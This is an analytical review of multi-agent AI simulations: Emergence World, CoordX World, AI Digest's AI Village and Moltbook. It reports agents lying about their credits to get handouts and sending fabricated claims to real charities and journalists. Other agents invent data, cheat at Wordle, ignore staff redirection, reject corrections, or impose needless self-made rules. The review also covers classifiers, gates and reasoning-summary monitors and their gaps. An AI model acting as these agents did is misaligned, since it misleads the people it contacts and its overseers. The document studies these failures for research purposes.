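Lies don't appear in the log as forbidden actions, so Akkil and colleagues searched for them separately. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flag any that seemed deceptive. The actions included public speech, private messages, plans and diary entries. The researchers then checked each flag against the town's records, especially the ledger of credits.

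| Town | Flags | Confirmed lies | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check | Share confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 43 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, with 18. In each, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left, would soon shut down and needed a credit, although the ledger recorded that it still had some. Agents in the mixed, Grok and Gemini towns used the same trick.

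The Claude agents were not necessarily the least honest. A plea sent to five neighbours counts as five lies, and all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also ran longer. Its ten agents told 0.12 confirmed lies per agent-day over 15 days, or 150 agent-days. The Grok agents told four lies in at most 40 agent-days, a rate of at least 0.10. There are too few cases to distinguish the two towns' rates.

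The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town from 29 March, when the log begins, to 6 April. The first two flags came on 7 April, and the other 27 over the following week. This pattern looks more like drift than anything in the mixed town does, and since every agent ran on Claude, they can't have learned it from another company's model. It might be chance, given how few episodes there were. But the absence of crime and fraud in the first nine days of the log fits poorly with Akkil and colleagues' view that a town's course is visible within the first week.

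The 11 declared experiments grew out of the residents' own laws. The Claude agents had required research claims to be testable, and they then started publishing false claims to see whether anyone would catch them. Anvil, for instance, asked Spark to post one on a blog or the billboard. The legislation rewarded such tests. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether to count them as violations. A society's author might well object to them, because readers of the billboard can't tell which false posts belong to an experiment, and a law meant to make public claims more reliable had led agents to publish false ones on purpose.

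In the mixed town, the audit offers no support for the idea that Claude's agents had learned bad habits. None of the confirmed lies was theirs. The classifier had flagged them four times, but each time the agent had openly offered credits for a vote, which is a different offence and involved no falsehood. Two agents are too few to conclude that the mixed town made Claude more honest, either. Most of the confirmed lies came from Gemini's agents. (The exact split is uncertain, because the study attributes ten to Gemini and three to Grok, which is one more than the total of twelve.)

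A town that punished agents whenever the classifier flagged their claims would have punished some who told the truth. In the Gemini town, an agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and set a building on fire. Both accusations were true, but the classifier marked them as fabricated. Checking flags against a ledger prevents this where a ledger exists, but 17 of the 81 flags concerned claims that no record could settle, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger.

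The audit will also have missed some lies. The classifier received only 50 actions at a time and the first 300 characters of each, so it was unlikely to detect a misleading omission or a story that changed over several days. A few batches failed, and the program counted every action in them as honest. Another concern is that the classifier came from the same family of models as the agents in the Gemini town.

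Agents rarely followed through on corrupt offers. In their short existence, the Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two traded votes, and in one of these the recipient returned the money and disowned the deal. No bribe was completed, because the promised payment never arrived, the money was returned, or the target voted the other way. Counting offers would therefore make the Grok town look far more corrupt than counting completed deals.

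One of the confirmed falsehoods should probably be judged more leniently. The researchers said an agent in the mixed town had invented a resident called Lux. But the agents there had proposed creating Lux to make up for their losses, and the town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors drew up a welcome protocol, and Kade and Lovely published a letter to the newcomer. Lux never appeared on the list of residents, which contradicted the town hall's records. An agent who trusted those records would have had good reason to believe that Lux existed.

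## CoordX World: blocking forbidden acts compared with punishing them

Agents who broke the law in Emergence World faced no consequences. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town to find out what would change if the program enforced the rules. In their version, CoordX World, they compared refusing a crime before it takes effect with punishing the criminal afterwards. They report 79 main runs in four studies. They pre-registered each study, recording its hypotheses, conditions and run lengths before its main runs began.

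The researchers have an interest in the result. CoordX is a system for keeping records that several parties share without a central server. Two of the three researchers designed its protocol, and all three designed the rule language that blocks forbidden acts, introduced three weeks earlier in *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026). They disclose this, and they published their code and the logs of every run, so they could not easily hide an unwelcome result. Several of their hypotheses did fail. But pre-registration doesn't stop researchers from choosing tests that suit their own system, and this matters most for the fourth study.

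### A smaller and faster town

Emergence AI had released the original town's prompts, personas, constitution and logs, but not the program that ran it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues wrote their own program. They had asked Emergence AI for the original but had received no reply by the time they finished their work.

| | Emergence World | CoordX World |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | 15 days | 2 or 3 game days |
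| Places | More than 40 | 25 |
| Tools | More than 120 | 39 |
| Model | Four models, including Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.20 only |
| Income | Grants that agents vote on | Paid work shifts as well |
| Reward for crime | Little of value | Influence or credits, from Study 2 on |

They used only Grok because they considered it the hardest case, although the original Gemini town had recorded more crimes in total.

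Some of the changes were meant to produce enough crime to study. In the first two pilot runs, every agent died from lack of energy, so the researchers added the work shifts. From Study 2 on, a punch or a threat earned the criminal 80 points of Influence, which now determined how much a work shift paid, and a theft could bring in up to 40 credits. The researchers had looked for the smallest of three reward levels that produced at least ten crimes a day without enforcement. They therefore partly set the amount of crime in CoordX World, so comparisons between conditions are more informative than the totals.

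### Six ways to treat a crime

Each living agent takes one turn per game hour. Four of the tools are crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to a building. The conditions differ in what the program does when an agent calls one of them.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | The program carries out the crime. |
| Signed records only | The program stores a signed record of the call, then carries out the crime. |
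| Refusal | The program refuses the call. |
| Crime budget | The program allows a fixed number of calls to each crime tool and refuses the rest. |
| Punishment with witness proof | The program carries out the crime. If somebody reports it, chance decides whether the report succeeds. |
| Punishment with record proof | The program carries out the crime. A report succeeds whenever it matches a signed record. |

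Refusal and the crime budget are runtime gates. Both depend on what the researchers call a type, a short document of rules that the program checks before it carries out a call. Hyland-Wood and colleagues explain that a rule can use only the entry being checked and what came before it. That is enough to enforce a budget. If the invented town allowed two punches and the carter tried a third, the program would find two already in the record and refuse the call.

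The researchers based the budgets on the rates at which Australians become victims of each crime. They calculated how many crimes ten people would suffer in three years, treated each game day as a year, and multiplied the result by 1, 10, 30 or 100. They based the chance of witness proof on the rate at which New South Wales police clear up each crime, so a reported punch had a 30% chance of proof and a reported threat 48.6%. A successful report brought an immediate penalty. In every condition, the agents' prompt accurately described how the program would treat crime.

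### Refusal stopped the crimes and not the deaths

Study 1 ran three towns in each of seven settings for three game days. The table gives totals for the three towns in each setting. A town counted as collapsed if fewer than five of its ten agents were alive at the end.

| Setting | Towns that collapsed | Survivors (of 30) | Crimes | Attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 2 | 12 | 37 | 0 |
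| Signed records only | 1 | 12 | 26 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 15 | 0 | 87 |
| Budget at 1 times the Australian rate | 1 | 15 | 4 | 36 |
| Budget at 10 times | 0 | 17 | 21 | 33 |
| Budget at 30 times | 1 | 15 | 37 | 74 |
| Budget at 100 times | 2 | 12 | 16 | 0 |

No crimes occurred under refusal, because it blocks every forbidden act. Yet one of the three towns under refusal collapsed, with only three agents left alive. The others had run out of energy, some while they still had credits to recharge with, as in the original town. Blocking acts such as punching does not make agents recharge. One of the towns without enforcement also collapsed, although nobody there had committed a crime.

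Signing every action had no clear effect. A perfect log provides good evidence, but it affects the simulation only when a gate, a punishment system or a person uses it.

No town exceeded its crime budget. The researchers had expected to find a multiplier at which towns became unstable, but found none. Towns with the loosest budget had fewer crimes than those with the next loosest, and the program never refused anything there, so these differences probably reflect chance more than the budgets.

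In one town with a budget of 30 times the Australian rate, agents used up their budget for threats and moved on to punching. Each crime tool had its own budget, so a limit on the mildest crime left a more serious one available. An author who wants only a few brawls a week could give all harmful acts one shared budget, or weight a punch more heavily than a threat. The researchers didn't try this, though they conclude that a gate has to cover every harmful action, not only the common one.

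The researchers also didn't measure how much refusal hinders agents who behave well. They removed four of the 39 tools, choosing those four because using them was a crime. Most authors will find it harder to choose which actions to forbid.

### Punishment and the police station

For Study 2, the researchers made the program automatically recharge any agent that reached zero energy and had credits, so that fewer agents would starve. They ran five towns in each of four conditions for three game days. All five towns under refusal survived, still had agents voting on the last day, and had no crimes. The program refused 37 attempts across these five towns.

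Towns with punishment had more crime than towns without any enforcement. There were 267 crimes where proof came from witnesses and 260 where it came from records, compared with 191 without enforcement. But agents reported only 16% of crimes under witness proof and 4% under record proof. They could report a crime only at the police station, and few victims went there.

Study 3 therefore let agents file a report from anywhere. It compared only the two kinds of punishment, over two game days. Each row of this table gives totals for five towns, with Anchor, the conflict mediator, shown separately from the other nine agents.

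| Study and condition | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the others | Reports | Reports proven | Crimes against reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, witness proof | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| 2, record proof | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| 2, refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, witness proof | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
| 3, record proof | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 | 17 |

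Agents in Study 3 reported about a third of crimes under both record proof and witness proof. Record proof raised the share of reports that succeeded to 92%, from 42% under witness proof. The three reports that failed under record proof matched no crime. Towns with record proof also had fewer crimes overall (118, compared with 154 under witness proof), and fewer in four of the five pairs of towns that the researchers had planned to compare.

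That is weak evidence that certain proof reduces crime, because if the two conditions were equally effective, record proof would still come out ahead in at least four of five pairs about 19% of the time. The researchers had set an easier test in both studies, requiring only three pairs out of five, which would happen by chance half the time. The two towns in a pair shared the program's random choices but not the model's, so they were not close matches. Under record proof in Study 2, one town had 2 crimes and another had 123. With only three to five towns per condition, the results can't show how large an effect to expect in other towns, so the researchers ran no significance tests. The zero under refusal doesn't have this uncertainty because it follows from how the gate works.

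The figures for the other nine agents look more encouraging. In Study 2, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 under witness proof and 9 under record proof. *Law in Silico* (2025) also found that simulated crime rates fell as the punishment agents were told to expect grew more severe, reaching zero at "serious consequences likely". Its agents made one-off decisions and did not experience the results.

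Two details complicate this reading. The nine agents committed crimes about twice as often per day in Study 3 as under the same conditions in Study 2, even though reporting had become easier and more common. The prompts also differed. Agents read that a reported crime "is always proven" under record proof and that it "may be proven" under witness proof, so any difference between the two could come from the wording. An author would welcome that result, since adding a sentence to a prompt is easier than building a system of signed records. To separate the effects of wording and proof, Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest running towns with record proof but telling the agents only that a reported crime may be proven.

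### When crime stops paying

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also worked out whether crime was worthwhile for an agent that wanted Influence. A threat gained 80 points and a proven report cost 210. If *r* is the share of threats that somebody reports and *p* is the chance that a report succeeds, the average cost of a threat is

*r* × *p* × 210

and crime stops paying once this exceeds 80, which happens when

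*r* > 80 / (210 × *p*)

With record proof, *p* is 1, so agents would have to report just over 38% of threats. With witness proof, *p* is 0.486, and they would have to report more than 78%.

| | Record proof | Witness proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a report succeeds | 1 | 0.486 |
| Reporting rate at which crime stops paying | 38% | 78% |
| Average cost of a threat if agents report 33% | 69 | 34 |
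| Average profit from a threat if agents report 33% | 11 | 46 |

On average, crime therefore still gained agents more points than it lost them in both conditions of Study 3. Under record proof, only about five more reports per hundred threats would have reversed this. Under witness proof, agents would have had to file more than twice as many reports as they did. Punches would be even harder to deter, because a report of a punch had only a 30% chance of success. If a proven punch also carried a 210-point penalty, the average penalty would be 63 points even if every punch were reported, and punching would still be a net gain.

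An author could instead raise the penalty, but at a reporting rate of 33%, it would need to be about 500 points for witness proof to deter threats. A penalty that large might work on agents that weigh consequences, but it would also make every mistaken conviction more damaging.

Getting more reports may be difficult because reporting is risky. In Study 3, criminals committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them, in towns that had 57 proven reports in total. An agent that weighed its own interests might well keep quiet and hope that a neighbour would report the crime instead.

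A simulated market provides some evidence of this. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents trade goods for 200 rounds and added programmed cheats, who took goods without delivering their own. Honest agents could pay to punish a cheat, or pay a fee to file a complaint in court. Both systems left them worse off than having no system, with total gains of 685 and 852 points per agent respectively, compared with 1,209. Ng and Shen report that agents left the punishing to others, and that the fee and the fines for invalid complaints deterred them from going to court. An automatic regulator, which fined and suspended cheats without needing a complaint, did slightly better than no system, at 1,288.

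The best result, 1,556, came from a mediator that carried out both sides of a trade if both traders asked for it, so neither could cheat. Like refusal in CoordX World, this prevents the offence, but traders could choose whether to use it. Ng and Shen ran each system only once, so the ranking could change with more runs, but the gap between the mediator and the two systems that charged victims is large.

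Any system that relies on residents' reports is also vulnerable to false ones. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), systems resisted abuse better when they tracked each agent's reliability over time and raised penalties for repeated misbehaviour.

The deterrence calculation also assumes that the criminal cares about Influence. In six extra runs of Study 2, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence. Crime fell in three runs and rose in the other three compared with the matching towns, so the reward doesn't seem to have been essential to most of the crime.

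### The persona that asked for trouble

Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in Study 2 and 86% in Study 3. Hyland-Wood and colleagues took its persona from the original town. The persona includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and lists "physical confrontations" among the means. Anchor's ultimate aim is a civilisation that grows through conflict.

Punishing such a character gives it more of the conflict it is supposed to seek. In the reasoning the model wrote for Anchor, a report counted as further conflict rather than as a drawback. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties in Study 3. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one game hour, which is the agent's next turn. Only eight penalties were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, when little time remained to commit one.

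The penalty took away some of Anchor's Influence, but the program put the same persona in its prompt on the next turn. Punishment might change a person's behavior by changing what that person wants or fears, but Anchor's wants were written in its persona, which the penalty didn't edit. Refusal didn't change them either. Anchor made 109 of the 124 attempts that the program refused in Studies 1 and 2, even though it was told in its prompt that crime was impossible in those towns. Those attempts harmed nobody because the program blocked them.

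The author had written the breach into the character, so Anchor was following its description from the start, not drifting from it. A monitor that compared its conduct with its persona would have found little wrong. Resending the persona, which helps characters that have drifted, would only have repeated the request for conflict.

Anchor's persona doesn't fully explain the violence, because it also suggests making town hall proposals, posting on the public billboard and using credits as leverage. In the original Claude town, Akkil and colleagues report, Anchor proposed the law on testable research claims. In the Grok town, Anchor was trading punches on the first evening. The persona made violence one acceptable way to play the part, and the model determined how often Anchor chose it. Such hints also don't all have the same effect. Blackbox's persona includes advice to take what it can, but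 Blackbox was among the nine who rarely committed crimes in CoordX World.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that any agent could be prompted into committing more crimes. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and never changed a persona. Running the same towns with "physical confrontations" deleted from Anchor's description would show how much of the crime depended on those two words. It would also test punishment more fairly, because these studies mostly tested it on one character who had a reason to welcome it.

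An author can avoid the problem by comparing each persona with the town's laws before the first run, which takes a few minutes for ten short descriptions. If a persona contradicts a law by accident, the author can edit the persona. If the author wants a brawler in the town, the persona can stay as it is, but then only a gate will reliably limit what the brawler does.

### When the referee cheats

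In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. The researchers acknowledge that simpler tools, such as an ordinary central log and a guard that blocks the crime tools, could have done the same job. Only Study 4 tested whether their own system was needed. It divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which could act as the central referee.

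While the referee was honest, there were no crimes. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let its own organisation's agents commit 71 crimes, all of them by Anchor, and had innocent agents from the other two organisations punished 55 times. A shared record that each organisation checked for itself prevented both the crimes and the wrongful punishments. The cheating followed a fixed script and the shared record's success followed from its design, so the experiment is better read as a demonstration than a discovery.

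Most people who build simulated towns run the whole program themselves and can use an ordinary gate, but they could still learn from how the residents behaved. No agent proposed removing anyone from the cheating organisation, and agents kept sending complaints to a referee that had never upheld one. Builders shouldn't count on residents to work around a bug in the gate, though many rejected complaints would be a good reason to look for one.

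### Threats without the tool

Most of the crimes in CoordX World were threats, which agents can also make through the ordinary speech tool. If the program refuses Anchor's call to the intimidation tool, Anchor gains no Influence but can still threaten Flora in speech. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that agents under refusal could still insult or mislead one another, or agree to act against a third, but they didn't measure how often this happened. Crimes were counted as successful calls to four tools, so a town with zero crimes might still have had plenty of threats.

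The same goes for lies. The original Claude town had no crimes but had the most confirmed lies. Refusal could make soft violations more common if agents who can't steal credits start persuading their neighbours to hand them over. Nobody has checked the CoordX logs for this, although they are public.

Ng and Shen's market shows how much harm permitted speech can do. After programmed cheats failed to ruin the market, the researchers replaced them with language-model agents and rewrote their instructions several times to make them more damaging. The most effective version mentioned a real trade and added an invented motive. In the town, the guard might tell the baker that the miller did sell flour at a fair price last week, but keeps the best of it for the carter. The baker can confirm the sale, but no record shows what the miller intended.

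These messages, together with a flood of tempting but dishonest offers, reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%. Over the 50 rounds after the first of these agents arrived, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with one another than when the simpler cheats were present. The mediator still protected every trade that both sides brought to it, but it could not help traders who no longer trusted each other enough to make an offer.

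## AI Village: long runs with human supervisors

In the AI Village, it is mostly people who decide what happens when an agent breaks a rule, whereas in CoordX World a program did. AI Digest, a non-profit that tracks what AI systems can do, opened the Village on 1 April 2025 with four agents and has run it every weekday since. AI Digest's staff watch the agents and step in when they think it necessary.

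Each agent in the AI Village is a current language model with its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account, and all the agents share a group chat (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*, 2026). They act as themselves rather than as written characters in an invented town. The staff give them an open-ended goal, such as organising an event, and replace it after one to four weeks. The main authored bounds are therefore the goal and the prompt's guidance on how to pursue it. The agents email real people, so a breach can do harm outside the simulation.

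Each agent writes its own memory. After every 40 actions, such as clicks and messages, the program has it record whatever it chooses to keep, then starts a new session with those notes in the prompt. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, and the agent shortens them when they get too long. Unlike Smallville's characters, a Village agent therefore mostly sees its own summary of the past, though it can also search the Village's history.

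Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, points out in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) that these summaries tend to keep a conclusion and lose the doubt attached to it. If the baker in the invented town noted that the miller might have flour on Friday, a rewrite or two could turn the note into "flour arrives Friday", and the baker would start taking orders for bread.

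Tekofsky, who works on the Village, stresses in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026) that events there show that something can happen but not how often. The Village normally runs one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory. If that copy misbehaves, nobody can tell whether a second copy with a different history would have done the same.

### Goals the agents left behind

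Between April and December 2025, the staff set 16 goals for 19 models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were the most likely to leave the assigned work, sometimes spending weeks on spreadsheets instead. In September, a whole group of agents abandoned a debate tournament to document software bugs, although Binksmith repeatedly told them to get back to debating. According to a machine-written summary on AI Digest's site, 48% of the bugs they reported could not be reproduced. Logging a bug is sensible in the middle of a task, so this looks like goal drift, in which a subgoal replaces the goal.

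Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and blamed the computer. During a competition to sell merchandise, it recorded these failures in its memory as system errors, which led it to expect that the next failed click would be one too. It spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, and published a plea for help. Its complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers. The staff eventually fixed its computer and persuaded it that it wasn't trapped.

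The false belief that wasted the most time came from o3. While the agents were organising an event, o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. The others believed it, and every agent spent more than eight hours looking for a way to use the list. The Village ran for two hours a day at the time, so this took at least four days.

A small side experiment suggests a plausible origin for the contact list, though it involved a different task. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) describes how o3, starting with an empty memory, got stuck when asked to open a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. Tekofsky then compared the models' records and found that o3 was unusually likely to invent placeholder data and later forget that it was fake. In a 2026 interview with Thing of Things, *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality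 tests*, Tekofsky says o3 had fooled itself.

Another of o3's inventions failed because Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked it. Viewers, who could still write in the chat at that time, wanted a public vote on whether o3 should keep leading the event. When they asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without checking the votes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3. Any agent could also have checked the contact list by asking o3 to open it.

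### Three hundred emails

In the autumn of 2025, the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking which benefits a person qualifies for, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool while declining it, and that this made the rejection "social proof".

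The agents exaggerated the claim more as they repeated it. In later emails, they wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that it had adopted the tool, and then that it was deploying the tool around the world. Opus 4.1 had received a rejection of its own and understood it correctly. It still wrote some of the most exaggerated emails, even though its memory contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim.

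The agents also promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists, this time without being misled by a reply they had misread. Most of the Claude agents wrote accurate emails at first, but after five to ten they began inventing details, including teachers who used the game in class and testimonials from players. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate emails, while GPT-5 sent seven with the same sort of inventions as the Claude agents' emails.

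Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two projects. Most contained fabricated claims, but only a few dozen reached anybody, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Chance, rather than any bound the authors had set, limited the harm.

The staff discovered this only after the agents had sent the emails. The staff had done better a few weeks earlier, when they stopped the agents from misinforming human volunteers about payment and ethics approval for an experiment the agents had designed. An experiment is easier to supervise because there is an obvious time to review the plans, whereas later emails in a campaign can be false even if the first ones are honest.

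### What a review of reasoning can find

When Tekofsky wrote about the emails in November 2025, the staff had never noticed an agent stating in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then doing so. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. For example, agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken. Some of these cases may date from after November, but the staff had probably missed many of them during ordinary monitoring.

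The result is about one case per 1,700 summaries. That would be a very misleading estimate of how often the agents said false things, because the review searched for stated intent to deceive, and most of the false emails came without any. When Sonnet 3.7 made up engagement figures for the puzzle game, it reasoned only that such figures would demonstrate relevance. An agent like o3, which has forgotten that its data is invented, has no intent to deceive and so can't state one. A summary can also leave out the sentence in which an agent states its intent.

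To catch the Heifer claim, the staff would have had to compare the outgoing emails with the reply in the inbox. Akkil and colleagues did something similar in Emergence World when they checked agents' claims of being short of credits against the credit ledger. Neither check requires judging what an agent meant.

### What the staff tried

The agents often take up a new goal immediately. Tekofsky recalls giving the Village an instruction while the agents were busy with other things, and all ten thanked her and changed direction at once. During the debates, however, they needed repeated reminders. A new goal limits how long one project can occupy the group, but the agents keep their habits because their memories persist. In January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, the GPT agents instead ran an infrastructure team for the election.

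Changes to the prompt helped most with narrow faults. Early agents often described doing a task instead of doing it, and Tekofsky says this improved after the staff told them to actually do things. Newer models joined over the same months, which may explain some of the improvement. When Sonnet 4.5 kept stopping early, once with 80 minutes left, the staff added an automatic nudge for idle agents. Sonnet started working again only after repeated nudges.

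The staff took longer to settle the rule on emails. Over the 2025 holidays, the agents pursued a goal of performing "acts of kindness" by sending unsolicited thank-you emails. Some recipients regarded these as spam, and one, the programmer Rob Pike, was furious. Willison (2026) cites the incident in arguing that people should approve any agent action that affects outsiders. The staff told the agents that winter not to send unsolicited messages, apparently only after the thank-you emails rather than as soon as they found the fabricated ones.

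By June 2026 they had also added a tool that agents use to request approval for a message, giving its recipient and proposed text. The staff approve a message only if it would give the recipient substantial value. The prompt includes an instruction not to send a message the staff have refused. The tool is close to a runtime gate, but as Binksmith describes it, the agents still have their email accounts and have to remember to ask. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AI agents outside the Village.

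*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026), a report by the Village's staff, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models then began to impose stricter limits on themselves than the prompt did. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging or bothering anyone, even though its goal was to contact other AI agents, which the staff allow without approval. An author who adds a prohibition should therefore check whether the agents still do what is still allowed.

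Closing the chat to human viewers in the summer of 2025 ended the trolling and random errands, and made it easier to tell which ideas were the agents' own. The fabricated emails came afterwards, so human mischief can't explain them. But viewers had also been useful, and not only when they demanded a vote on o3. In 2025, with people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. A year later, more capable agents raised $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to viewers losing interest, partly because they could no longer join in and partly because AI agents had become less of a novelty.

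The staff retired o3 after months of it repeatedly spreading invented information. This removed one source of false beliefs but didn't make the other agents less willing to accept them, and o3 had sent none of the emails about Heifer. Tekofsky reports that o3's successor, GPT-5.2, had neither shown the spreadsheet habit nor invented resources, but it had only joined near the end of 2025 and started with a fresh memory. Later, the staff usually split the chat into one room for the most capable models and another for the rest, which should at least slow the spread of false claims between the groups.

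### Gemini's second crisis

Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed, and in 2026 it relapsed. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming that an intelligent adversary was working against it through its computer. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), this had gone on for weeks when the staff stepped in on 22 June. This time they asked the other agents to help and let them control Gemini's computer remotely.

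Gemini's first plan was to dismantle its firewall, but several agents urged it not to and proposed ordinary network tests instead. The tests succeeded, and Gemini withdrew its claim about the adversary. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026) puts the whole recovery at nine minutes, although timestamps in the machine-written summary on AI Digest's site suggest the tests came about an hour after the staff's message. The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later.

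The agent accepted assigned goals again but was no better at achieving them, and it now blamed bugs instead of an adversary. The intervention had removed its most dramatic belief, but the agent still made the misclicks that had led to that belief.

In 2025, agents had also spread the contact list by agreeing with one another, so a group of agents can't be relied on to correct a false belief. In this case, the group proposed a test whose result didn't depend on what any of them thought. An author who wants characters to correct one another would probably do better to supply such tests than to encourage discussion.

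### When agents reject a correction

Human supervisors can also fail to persuade the agents. Kozobarich describes a day that agents spent searching for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Their logs proved only that they had searched. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that presented the episode as a choice to trust the agents' shared experience over official statements.

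A similar thing happened in a game where the agents built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into it. The group voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had technical trouble. The next day, a staff member confirmed the trouble had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed to have platform issues.

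Correcting agents in the chat is therefore not enough, because each agent decides what to write down about the correction. Whoever runs a simulated town could ask the characters a day later what they remember and edit any wrong entries in their memories. If the result of the vote matters, the program can reverse it without waiting for anyone to agree.

### Which failures remain

Models improved during 2025. Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro despair, and the agents of late 2025 made up less information and stayed on task for longer. But the staff's 2026 report says that many agents have drifted from their goals over time. DeepSeek-V3.2 tries to recruit other agents for its own schemes and has the highest detected rate of deceiving them. Gemini models still make up data, and GPT-5.5 cheated at the word game Wordle. The staff have not caught the Claude agents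 cheating, though those agents wrote most of the fabricated emails.

Agents also still accept poor ideas from one another. When the goal was to train a leader for themselves, GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models at the time, immediately agreed and expanded it. Opus 4.7's memory seems to have primed it to seek consensus. But agents now resist more often. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along when DeepSeek pushed an invented performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro during its recovery.

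These examples come from a report that selected them to match an incident among OpenAI's own research agents, so they are weak evidence of how common each failure is. They do show that newer models, including some released a year after o3, can still fail in these ways.

Meanwhile, the amount of agent activity to watch has grown much faster than anyone could follow. The last column shows the number of agents multiplied by the hours they run.

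| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agent-hours per weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | 40–50 |
| June 2026 | More than 15 | 4 | More than 60 |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | 216 |

The staff send only one to four steering messages in a typical week. They hold back partly to see how far the agents diverge when left alone, so a late intervention doesn't always mean that nobody had noticed the problem. But Binksmith concedes that the staff miss a lot. Unless they hand the transcripts to automated monitors, they need more people to read them, and in June 2026 they opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page now advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who will read through them.

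## Moltbook and the claim that isolated societies must lose their alignment

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that resembles Reddit. Unlike the AI Village, where one small staff sets the goals, Moltbook has no common goal, and thousands of owners each set up their own agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened the site in late January 2026, and six weeks later Meta announced that it was buying it, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*.

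*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) argues that a society of agents that keeps improving itself without contact with people must lose its alignment, meaning its agreement with human values. If the same were true of the bounds an author sets, the author could never leave a self-improving town to itself. The paper offers a proof, a set of examples from Moltbook and an experiment, and these differ a good deal in strength.

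### Who was posting

Most owners built their agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer. A personality file, much like a persona, describes the agent's tone, interests and limits. A second file, which Moltbook supplies, contains instructions to check the site every four hours or more and suggests topics, such as something the agent has helped its owner with.

Moltbook presented itself as a site where only agents could post, but at first it had no way to tell agents from people. The security company Wiz found that a person could post as an agent by sending the server a simple request. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli of Wiz had an agent register a million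 accounts. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of the society's size.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were involved. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas one prompted by a person should post less regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

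These figures are rough. The test leaves out the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times, and Li had no posts of known origin to check it against. An outage in early February could also have distorted the results. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except for one gap of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the outage. Over 20 gaps, the average is 6 hours and the standard deviation is about 8.7, a ratio of about 1.5. If the calculation includes the outage, the test counts this agent as human-influenced even though it was otherwise regular.

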